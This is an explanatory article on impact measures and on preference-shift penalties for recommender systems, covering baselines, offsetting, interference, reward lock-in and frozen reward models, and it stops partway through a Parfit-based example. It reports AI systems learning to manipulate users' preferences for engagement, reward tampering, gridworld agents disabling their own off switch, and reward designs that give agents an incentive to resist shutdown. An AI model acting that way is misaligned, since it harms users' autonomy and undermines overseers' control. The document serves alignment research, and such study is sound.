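# Preference-shift penalties: impact measures applied to human minds

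## What is a preference-shift penalty?

A preference-shift penalty lowers an artificial intelligence (AI) system's reward when the system changes what a person wants. Researchers have developed it mainly for recommenders, the systems that choose which videos, articles or posts a user sees next. A recommender rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by turning its users into people who click more, and the penalty counts against that gain. The idea comes from earlier AI safety work on impact measures, which penalize a system for changing its environment more than its task requires. The usual example is a robot that should carry a box across a room without breaking the vases on the way. A preference-shift penalty applies the same idea to a person's preferences, which the system should leave undisturbed.

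### Impact measures

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called its reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

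Side effects come from what the designer leaves out of the reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a part for the task and a part for how the system should treat everything else around it. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the system for that task. The other part would have to cover everything that could go wrong along the way, and whatever the designer forgets carries no penalty. The paper focuses on side effects that would remain even if the agent found the best possible policy for the reward as written, so better training would not remove them.

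An impact measure replaces the missing list with one general charge for change:

R = R_task − λ · d(state, baseline)

R_task is the reward that the designer wrote. The baseline is the state from which change is measured, and the deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The scale λ (lambda) sets how heavily each unit of change is penalized. Lindner and colleagues take their reason for penalizing change itself from earlier work by Rohin Shah and co-authors: people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a rule against large changes is a rough stand-in for the part of the reward that nobody wrote.

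An impact penalty should still let an agent make some irreversible changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. An agent that must get from one point to another as fast as possible can walk through a vase or around it, while an agent that must make an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on all irreversible acts would save the vase but prevent the omelette. With a penalty, the first agent walks around the vase because the short delay reduces its reward by less than the penalty for breaking the vase, and the second still makes the omelette because the reward for it exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs.

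The baseline, the deviation measure and the scale are separate choices. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines, all of which have known defects. The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent started. It can reward the agent for blocking changes that other people cause, which is called interference. The inaction baseline is the state that would have come about if the agent had never acted, meaning that it always took a "no-op", an action that counts as doing nothing. This baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own work after collecting the reward, which is called offsetting. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have come about if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It misses delayed harm unless the designer adds a forecast.

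The choice of deviation measure matters too. If d only measures whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach.

If λ is too small, the side effects remain, and if it is too large, the agent can't do its job. A common procedure is to start high and lower λ until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values may be narrow, so a single step down can turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage.

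### Putting a person in place of the room

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) apply this approach to people in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent a user's preferences at each moment as a list of numbers, and each item on offer as another list of the same length. To calculate the value the user gets from engaging with an item, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A preference shift is a change in the user's list. Their slides for a talk on the paper show it as movement along a line between dry journalism and sensationalized news.

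"Preference" here means only what the system's model infers from behaviour, and the inference is crude. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that current methods for learning what people want also pick up moods, mistaken beliefs and passing temptations, so a method may infer from a user's clicks that she prefers clickbait. They therefore speak of a person's "cognitive state", and a penalty built on such a model applies to changes in any part of that state.

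A recommender can gain from shifting a user's preferences. Suppose a catalogue covers two subjects, with items at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A user equally interested in both, at about (0.7, 0.7), gets about 0.7 from any item. If her taste narrows to (1, 0), every item on the first subject gives her 1, so she has become easier to satisfy with the same catalogue. Carroll and colleagues name two ways this can happen. There may be more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a neutral one. The recommender can also suggest items she will engage with more reliably if her choices become less random.

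A recommender that aims only at the next click has less to gain from changing a user's preferences, because the change takes time and the benefit comes later. Most recommenders used to work that way, but companies such as YouTube and Meta have since turned to reinforcement learning, often with long-run engagement as the goal. Over a long horizon, changing the user early can increase later engagement enough to make up for any lost at first. A system can learn to do this without anyone intending it. According to Carroll and colleagues, the way a user's preferences respond to content is part of the system's environment, so the system has to model it, at least implicitly, to maximize reward.

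Ordinary engagement metrics miss the problem because they score each click by the user's preferences at the moment of clicking, regardless of what she preferred before. The 2022 paper calls such metrics "preference-change-agnostic". A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well as long as she stayed engaged. Like other side effects left out of an objective, the change in her preferences doesn't lower the score. Carroll and colleagues describe an incentive for recommenders to do harm in this way, but they wrote that nobody had yet measured how often it happens.

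### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The 2024 paper has an example small enough to work by hand. At each step, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores being shown the material at −100, and influenced Bob scores it at +100. Carroll and colleagues give the payoffs of doing nothing in an appendix, in a second example about a fitness assistant that they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

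| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

The system scores each step by the preferences that Bob has at that step, as an engagement metric would. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing conspiracies at every step earns −100 once and then 100 for each of the remaining H − 1 steps. With a horizon of two, doing nothing earns 20 and showing conspiracies earns 0. With a horizon of three, doing nothing earns 30 and showing conspiracies earns 100, and every further step widens the gap by 90. A planner with a horizon above two therefore always influences Bob, although he starts out strongly against it.

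Now add a penalty. The baseline is natural Bob, since that is how he would be if the system did nothing. Let d be 1 for every step that Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist and 0 for every other step, and set λ at 40. Over three steps, constant influence now earns

−100 + (100 − 40) + (100 − 40) = 20,

against 30 for doing nothing, so the best policy is to leave Bob alone.

Whether the penalty works depends on the horizon. At three steps any λ above 35 is enough, but at ten steps λ has to exceed roughly 78. A λ of 50 protects Bob over three steps but fails over four, where influence earns 50 and inaction 40. The penalty holds for every horizon only if λ is at least 90, because the system earns 90 more per step from an influenced Bob than from a natural one. A designer who tunes λ on short interactions and then deploys the system for long ones could end up with a penalty that no longer works.

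The pattern does not depend on Bob's numbers, which are invented. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every optimal policy for it leaves the person with different preferences than inaction would. They prove a theorem for simple deterministic settings with two preference states, where the person cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward after the shift exceeds the best average without it, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive.

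Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem. In another of their examples, clickbait raises engagement immediately but leaves users disillusioned later. A system that plans only one step ahead therefore always serves clickbait, while one that plans further ahead does not.

A sceptic could object that if the example's payoffs are right, Bob gains more than he loses, so perhaps the system ought to influence him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this conclusion assumes that a person's good is a sum over moments and that the scores of natural Bob and influenced Bob lie on a common scale. Both assumptions are contested. One might also argue that natural Bob, if he hated the prospect, would have scored it far below −100, in proportion to the years ahead of him. But influenced Bob could then raise his own score in reply, and the adjustments would never end.

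The paper calls the case "normatively ambiguous". Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy-theory material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to do so, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best by the preferences of both. A designer who makes natural Bob the penalty's baseline has therefore sided with him, and the formula gives no reason for that choice. The reason has to come from a view about which changes in a person deserve trust.

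### Safe shifts as a baseline

In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask the designer to name some "safe shifts", preference changes that the designer is willing to trust, and they penalize a recommender for moving users away from those. They do not try to define good and bad changes in general. Their main candidate for a safe shift is the natural preference shift, the change that would have happened without the recommender's influence. They accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so some harmless changes will be penalized too. They also connect their approach to impact measures: "Our notion of safe shifts corresponds to the choice of baseline in this literature".

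Kanwal and Tran's later paper, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), keeps the same structure. At each step, it measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and those under a baseline policy. Instead of weighting these distances by λ, it admits a policy only if their total over time stays within a fixed budget and no single distance exceeds a second limit. Under a penalty, a high enough score from influenced Bob always outweighs the deduction, whatever the value of λ. With the same d over three steps, however, any budget below 2 rules out constant influence regardless of the score. A budget still needs a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open. They suggest minimal intervention for some settings and comparison with a human tutor for education.

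If safe shifts are a baseline, they may well fail in the same ways as other baselines. A recommender with this penalty might have an incentive to keep a user from changing her mind on her own, just as an agent with a starting-state baseline has an incentive to block changes it did not cause. Or the recommender might help her acquire a new interest, collect the engagement, and then steer her back to where she would have been without the recommender.

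A difference between rooms and people could also make matters worse. The reason to leave a room alone is that its occupants arranged it, but people have only partly arranged their own preferences. Kanwal and Tran note that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where someone's existing course reflects addiction or discrimination. The analogy, which Carroll and colleagues drew in a single sentence, therefore raises the larger question of whether a preference-shift penalty that uses the formula of impact measures also has their known failures, especially offsetting.

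## How do the three baselines of impact measures work, and how does each fail?

Interference and offsetting are easiest to see with physical objects such as vases and doors. Let s_0 be the state in which the agent starts, s_t the state after t steps and s′_t the baseline state for that step, so that the penalty is λ · d(s_t, s′_t). In this notation the three baselines are:

- Starting state: s′_t is always s_0.
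- Inaction: s′_t is the state that t no-ops in a row would have produced from s_0.
- Stepwise inaction: s′_t is the state that a single no-op would have produced from s_{t−1}, the actual state one step earlier.

The stepwise baseline therefore takes in each of the agent's actions one step after it happens.

The no-op needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In a 2017 paper on low-impact AI, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein compared the actual world with one in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ, because an agent that does nothing may still affect its surroundings by being there.

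### A vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a small environment to test for offsetting. A vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone.

This example uses invented numbers to compare which behaviour earns more reward, after the penalty, under each baseline. The scene lasts 20 steps, and the vase breaks at step 4 if it is left untouched. The agent takes the vase off the belt at step 1 and receives a one-time reward of 50. It can then stop, or it can put the vase back at step 2, in which case the vase breaks at step 6. On each step, d is 1 if the vase is broken in only one of the two states, actual and baseline, and 0 otherwise. Let λ = 2.

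| Baseline | Total if the vase stays off the belt | Total if the vase goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 20 |
| Inaction | 16 | 46 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 | 50 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 48 | 46 |

Under the starting-state baseline, the agent behaves well here only because its task happens to be to keep something as it was. Suppose the belt instead carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person who will eat it, and the agent has an unrelated task, such as walking to another square. The sushi was uneaten at the start, so once the person eats it, the agent is penalized for that change on every later step. The agent therefore does better if it takes the dish off the belt on its way past, a failure called interference.

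Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later defined interference formally. Their test removes the task reward, so that the agent receives only what the impact measure adds or subtracts. The measure creates an interference incentive if any policy then gets more reward than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The idea is that an agent should depart from the default course of events only to complete its task. The starting-state baseline fails this test in the sushi example, because taking away the sushi scores higher than doing nothing even when the agent has no task.

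The inaction baseline solves the sushi problem, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing. In the vase problem it leads to offsetting: the agent saves the vase, collects its reward of 50, and then puts the vase back to be destroyed. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have been broken from step 4 onwards, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and brings a penalty of 2 on each of the remaining 17 steps. The total penalty if the agent puts the vase back is only 4. The agent therefore ends with 46 if it destroys the vase it saved and 16 if it doesn't.

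Under the stepwise baseline, the rescued vase is part of the baseline from step 2 onwards and adds no further penalty. The agent therefore has no incentive to undo the rescue, but it also isn't penalized for doing so, and its total is 50 either way. At step 2 the vase is intact whether or not the agent puts it back on the belt. When the vase breaks at step 6, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the breakage is never penalized.

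The proposed remedy is the inaction rollout, a forecast of what would happen if the agent took only no-ops from now on. The designer runs one forecast from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and the penalty depends on how they differ. If the agent puts the vase back, the vase breaks in the forecast from the actual state but survives in the forecast from the baseline state. The agent is therefore penalized at step 2 for a breakage at step 6. In the last row of the table, each such difference adds a penalty of 2. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and would be penalized again for putting it back, so it leaves the vase alone after the rescue.

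Designers also have to decide how far ahead to look. One early version compared the forecasts at a single later step, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all future steps and give distant steps less weight.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The measure d in this example looks only at one vase. A general measure has to work without a list of the objects that matter, and the two best-known proposals do this by counting the options that the agent has left. Relative reachability is the average, over all states, of how much harder each has become to reach:

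d_RR(s_t, s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Here S is the set of all possible states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent could get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already in s, falls with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if the agent can never reach s. States that have become easier to reach count as zero.

Attainable utility preservation comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's paper *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It replaces states with a set of N auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had:

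d_AU(s_t, s′_t) = (1/N) · Σ_i |V_i(s′_t) − V_i(s_t)|.

V_i(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if the i-th auxiliary function were its goal. Because of the absolute value, the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. The auxiliary functions need not resemble anything people want. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even randomly generated ones produced cautious and effective behaviour.

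The original form of attainable utility preservation uses the stepwise baseline. According to *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), the measure compares the value of each action with the value of a no-op in the same state, then divides by the total value after the no-op. Naiff and Goel also point out that if a measure covers only the agent's own abilities, the agent could get around a limit on gaining abilities by building a second agent that has no such limit.

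### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square. Besides relative reachability and attainable utility, they included unreachability, which measures only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. They also varied whether the measures used discounting, which makes a state count as less reachable if it takes longer to get to, and whether gains counted as well as losses.

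Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. For every combination, the researchers tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best, so a poor result was not due to a badly chosen λ. They scored performance on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the failure the scene tests for.

In the sushi scene, only the starting-state baseline produced interference. With that baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility removed the dish and scored 0. Plain unreachability avoided interference only because no action could return the agent to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choice. With either inaction baseline, agents using any of the measures scored close to 1.

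In the vase scene, all eight versions of the penalty worked with the starting-state and stepwise baselines, and only the inaction baseline produced offsetting. With that baseline, five versions made the agent put the vase back on the belt. A sixth, attainable utility counting only losses, sometimes did so, which the researchers attributed to incomplete training. The two versions that never produced offsetting were undiscounted and counted only losses, so they did not penalize changes that the agent could reverse. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty for the agent to offset.

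Agents without a penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi scene and 0.98 in the vase scene, so in both scenes the wrong baseline was worse than no impact measure. The penalty itself gave the agent a reason to take away the sushi or break the vase.

A good baseline does not make up for a bad deviation measure. In a scene where the agent had to move a box out of its way, plain unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, because it penalized pushing the box into a corner no more than pushing it somewhere recoverable. In another scene, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, it did so under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses, but not under the versions that also counted gains.

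Stepwise inaction produced no interference or offsetting in these tests, but the tests were easy in two ways. The agent had a perfect simulator to predict the effects of a no-op, and neither the sushi scene nor the vase scene required the agent to start something harmful and then stop it.

In the later paper by Krakovna and colleagues, agents had less need for a simulator because they estimated the effect of no-ops from their own experience. Some agents learned only an approximate version of the measure, and these interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. The baseline was a policy of doing nothing from the start of the episode. The paper used this instead of the stepwise version because of a problem that rollouts had left unsolved.

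### The open door

Suppose an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. Under a stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes it does nothing afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but it would take an extra step and would not cancel the earlier penalty.

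The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door. The baseline always compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so the agent would keep incurring a penalty if the vase broke, and closing the door avoids this. Closing the door counts as offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action, but here it is what the owner would want.

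Victoria Krakovna gives a more alarming case in a forum post, Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent drives along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. It has to accelerate to start moving, after which a no-op keeps the car rolling. The rollout predicts the collision as soon as the agent accelerates, and the agent is penalised then, whether or not it later brakes. Hitting the pedestrian is now the default, so braking does not reduce that penalty and would probably add a new one. Armstrong replied that this makes the stepwise penalty inconsistent over time, because the agent has a reason to avoid the collision before it accelerates but not afterwards.

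Krakovna concludes that designers face a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The stepwise baseline counts each effect once and then treats it as normal, so it doesn't encourage the agent to undo the vase's rescue from the belt or to close the door it opened. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to do both. Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on how the effect relates to the task. An intact vase is the purpose of the rescue, while an open door is only a means of getting to the shop.

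Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a short stretch of actions at a time and compares the result with doing nothing over that stretch. This gives the agent a reason to close a door it has just opened, but not to reverse something it did a year ago. They regard long-range offsetting as more dangerous because other people may have made decisions in the meantime that depend on the change. However, the agent can still undo wanted effects within the stretch, and it ignores harm that arrives after the stretch ends.

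### Rewarding the finished task

Krakovna proposes going back to the inaction baseline, allowing offsetting, and using the task reward to prevent the harmful kind. The designer rewards the agent for every step on which the task remains done, instead of once on completion. In the belt example, the single reward of 50 becomes 2.5 for each step that the vase spends off the belt. Leaving it off for all 20 steps still earns 50, less the penalty of 34, for a total of 16. Putting it back at step 2 earns 2.5, less a penalty of 4, for a total of -1.5. The open door earns no task reward, so the agent still has a reason to close it. Krakovna thinks this is fair to ask of designers, since a task reward should describe what the agent is meant to achieve.

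Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. One is that a reward large enough to protect the task's results may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for other damage. Suppose the only way to get the vase off the belt also breaks a window, which adds a penalty of 2 on each of the 20 steps. With a reward of 2.5 per step, the agent would leave the vase where it is, but with 5 per step it would save the vase and break the window. So a designer who sets a high reward to be sure of preventing offsetting weakens the penalty everywhere else. The penalty would still lead the agent to choose a less damaging method that was just as quick, so this objection is strongest where no such method exists.

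Many tasks also have no finished state to reward, because they give reward at various points along the way. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, which an agent rewarded only once doesn't have after its work is done. This shutdown objection seems the most serious, since the fix for the broken-vase problem would create an incentive to resist human control.

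When designers cannot reward the finished state, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. In the belt example, the baseline restarts with the vase already safe, so the agent incurs no further penalty for leaving it alone. In the shopping example, the reward comes only at the shop, so the agent still has a reason to close the door on its way out. This hybrid needs rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects, and it works only if rewards are rare. If the agent received a reward at every step, the baseline would restart every time, which is the same as stepwise inaction.

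Lindner and colleagues propose separating the two kinds of offsetting by their causes. If the designer has a causal graph of the environment, a diagram of what causes what, the agent could be allowed to undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. The survival of the vase on the belt is such a consequence, so the agent would not be allowed to break the vase afterwards, but it could close the open door. This requires both a causal graph and a definite goal, and Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a definite goal as an open problem. In 2021 they concluded that offsetting remained unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline.

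### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines take doing nothing as the default. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. The stepwise baseline is affected more, because it compares the agent's action at every step with letting go of the wheel. The baseline that assumes inaction from the start has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

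A crash in the baseline distorts the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that on a winding road such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent would also be penalized for staying on the road, because it can pursue other goals far better with an undamaged car than with a wrecked one.

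Lindner and colleagues say that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues disagree in a later paper, saying that it should represent only what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it did not cause. That reasoning works well for the sushi example but is less convincing for the car, which would crash only because someone had put the agent in control. If nobody had ever switched the agent on, a person would be driving or the car would be parked. The definition of inaction, which makes little difference in a gridworld, therefore determines whether the baseline for the car includes a crash.

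One solution is to write a safe default by hand, such as following the road. But this takes expert knowledge and has to be done for each task, which is work that impact measures were supposed to spare designers. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy to serve as the default.

Another difficulty arises when small actions have large, unpredictable effects. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes the later weather just by moving. Almost anything it does leads to a world very different from the baseline, so the penalty either stops it from acting or has to be so weak that it misses real damage. They propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over all other disturbances, instead of comparing two exact histories. As of 2021, they knew of no working method built on this idea.

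### Recent work on the baseline

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on the older baselines or ask the designer to name a default. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, kept stepwise inaction and tested it in gridworlds based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a child trapped inside. In one gridworld, the vat stood on the agent's shortest path, and an agent with only a task reward smashed it to get past, freeing the trapped person at a rate of 0.987. With the side-effect penalty added, the rate fell to 0.003. The person was already trapped in the baseline, so the penalty applied to smashing the vat but not to leaving them there. Only a separate reward for the other person's welfare brought the rate back up, to 0.998.

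*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses attainable utility preservation as one part of a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. The single-step version defines the no-op as leaving the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the current state. Turner warned in 2020 that this baseline gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, since being switched off is a large change for it. Nayebi's design keeps the baseline and counters this incentive by giving deference to the human far more weight than the impact penalty.

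*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method for supervising AI systems that uses one cautious action for each state as the baseline, such as a no-op or handing the decision to someone else. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats the side effects of AI agents as something to insure, lets a contract fix the no-op in advance. An agent's payment or database entry then counts as a side effect if it changes a listed external system compared with that no-op and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse it. The contract sets the baseline for only one deployment, and the result depends on how good the contract is.

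Much of the work on side effects in agents built on language models does not involve the reward. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says earlier research tested agents mostly at the evaluation stage, for instance with simulated tools, and also used filters to block risky actions as the agent runs. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) names relative reachability as a precedent, but has people declare in advance how reversible each kind of action is. The agent then does not need to compute what would have happened without it, but its designers can no longer catch effects that nobody declared.

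In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) return to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of a world without the agent. They give that world its own rules for how it changes, so they don't need to decide which action counts as doing nothing. The value of what happens in that world is the threshold between helpful and harmful performance. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the threshold, but not far enough to count as a catastrophe. They use this baseline to judge an agent's results, not to train it. If the baseline were used in a penalty, it would work like the inaction baseline, and an agent that had rescued a vase from the belt would again have a reason to put it back.

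## What if the baseline is what the person wanted at the start?

The starting-state baseline needs little adjustment to work for a person. The designer records what the person wants before the system first acts, then counts every later difference from that record as change. For a recommender, the record is u_0, the user's list of preference numbers at step 0, and u_t is her list at step t. When Carroll and colleagues proposed safe shifts in 2022, u_0 was their first candidate, and they called it "very crude".

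A designer can use this record in two ways. A distance penalty keeps the ordinary task reward and subtracts λ · d(u_t, u_0), so the system loses reward for as long as the person differs from her starting point. The initial-reward objective, which Carroll and colleagues analysed in 2024, subtracts nothing. It scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

Σ_t R_0(s_t, a_t)

R_0 is the score that the person, as she was at step 0, would give to the system's taking action a_t in state s_t.

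If Bob starts in his natural state, the initial-reward objective protects him better than the distance penalty does. By natural Bob's scores, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps totals −300, while doing nothing totals 30. The sum excludes influenced Bob's enthusiasm, so the system gains nothing by producing it, however long the horizon. The objective also has no λ for the designer to tune.

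With one choice of distance, the two methods coincide. In the 2022 paper, the distance at each step is the engagement as the user's current preferences score it, minus the same engagement as her initial preferences would score it. If x is the item she picked and the designer subtracts this distance at full weight, the result is

x·u_t − (x·u_t − x·u_0) = x·u_0,

which is the initial-reward objective. At half weight, the system maximizes an even mix of the two scores.

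### Keeping people as they were

People's tastes also change without a recommender's influence, and a penalty on distance from u_0 applies to those changes too. Suppose a listener likes only pop when she joins a music service, and new friends will interest her in jazz at step 5 of 20. She engages equally with both, which gives the service a reward of 5 per step. Let d be 1 on every step that her taste includes jazz, and let λ be 2. If the service lets her taste change, it earns 100 minus a penalty of 32, or 68. Suppose it could instead bury jazz under extra pop for three steps, losing 1 in engagement on each, until her interest faded. It would then earn 97.

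This is the sushi problem again, with the listener's friends in place of the hungry person. The penalty also fails the test for interference that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020. Without the task reward, doing nothing earns −32 and burying the jazz earns 0, so the penalty alone gives the service a reason to interfere.

Raising λ makes this worse. With λ at 10, the penalty for letting the listener discover jazz is 160, more than all the engagement she provides. Time also makes it worse, because the longer someone uses a service, the more she would have changed anyway. If a teenager stays with the same recommender until she is thirty, her preferences will differ from u_0 in almost every respect, and the system will have had an incentive to resist each change. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2022 that a system trained blindly on distance from u_0 would actively try to keep preferences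 static, although people routinely change them.

Under the initial-reward objective, interference arises less directly. The objective does not penalize change, so the system has a reason to keep a person's preferences fixed only if new ones would lead her to act differently. Carroll and colleagues give an example based on *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which a robot and a human player make onion soup together. The player can put onions into pots or carry finished soups to the counter, and doing either job makes her like that job more. Let θ be the weight she puts on onions, from 0 to 1. Each onion she delivers moves θ halfway to 1, and each soup she carries halves it.

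The player starts at θ = 0, so apart from the score she cares only about carrying soups. She wanders to the far corner of the kitchen and notices she could drop an onion into a pot on her way back. This would take almost no effort and raise the score, but it would also move θ to ½, and she would then want to handle more onions herself. By her initial preferences, those onion deliveries are worth nothing beyond the score. The robot therefore has a reason to block her from the pot, or from picking up the onion at all, so that she never finds out she enjoys it.

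### Frozen preference models

Many existing training methods come close to the initial-reward objective without anyone choosing it as a baseline. In reward modelling, designers fit a model of what a person wants, then train a system to maximize the model's score. If they fit the model once and never update it, it scores every later action by the preferences the person had at that time.

Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot built this way for a user named Charlie. The designers learn a personal reward model from Charlie's current preferences and train the chatbot on long simulated conversations to score well on it. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the designers train the reward model, the chatbot will probably encourage those patterns, even if he would have questioned them later. Therapy is often meant to change a person's mind, but the frozen reward model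 assigns no reward for reaching a view that Charlie did not already hold.

Some researchers freeze preferences on purpose. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can raise their reward by interfering with the process that produces it. One variety is feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the human feedback that trains its reward function. As a possible present-day case of reward tampering, the paper mentions the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' emotional states to collect more "likes". One remedy it explores is to have the agent plan with its current reward function, so that the agent gains nothing by changing the function that will score it later. Carroll and colleagues identify one of the paper's algorithms with the initial-reward objective.

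They also find looser matches to this pattern. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person wants from her demonstrations, fits if giving the demonstrations does not change her. Rohin Shah and co-authors' method of inferring preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings also fits, although one room may reflect what someone wanted in different years. A language model trained over long simulated conversations would fit too, if it were judged by preferences its user had stated beforehand. All these comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions. In practice, a learned model usually blends the preferences of many people at many moments, including their passing moods, and a model fitted to data from a bad evening may use what a person wanted that evening as the baseline.

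### Reward lock-in

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him. The initial-reward objective then uses influenced Bob's scores, which give 300 to three steps of conspiracy theories and −300 to three steps of doing nothing. Yet Bob would return to his natural state if the system did nothing for a single step, so the system is now the only thing keeping him a conspiracy theorist.

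The distance penalty has the same defect. With influenced Bob as the baseline, each step that he begins in his natural state counts as a deviation. Doing nothing for three steps produces two such deviations and a total penalty of 80 when λ is 40. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout incurs no penalty, so a penalty meant to protect Bob from influence would give the system a reason to influence him.

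Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, where a system unnaturally keeps one person at a particular reward function throughout their interaction. They adapted the term from "value lock-in", a worry about advanced AI fixing the values of whole societies. Even if Bob had a small chance at each step of returning to his natural state by himself, the best policy under the initial-reward objective would be to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist whenever he did, ignoring what he wanted by then.

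Updating the model from time to time may not free Bob. The system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, so when the designers ask him again what he wants, he says more of the same. An update helps only if it happens during an escape. If he has a 1% chance of escaping at each step and the system wins him back on the next, the designers would find natural Bob at about one update in a hundred. Updating more often would make that happen sooner, but it would not improve the odds at any single update.

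Bob's payoffs also fit a happier example. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She wants no nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants them always, even for times when she will be tired and won't welcome them. A trainer that judges everything by her initial preferences never nudges her if she signs up tired and always nudges her if she signs up energized. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say which policy is right for Diana, but the day she happened to sign up is a poor reason for choosing either.

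### The man who wanted to be a poet

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences can lead the system to push her away from them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though a poet's life might not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would come to dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

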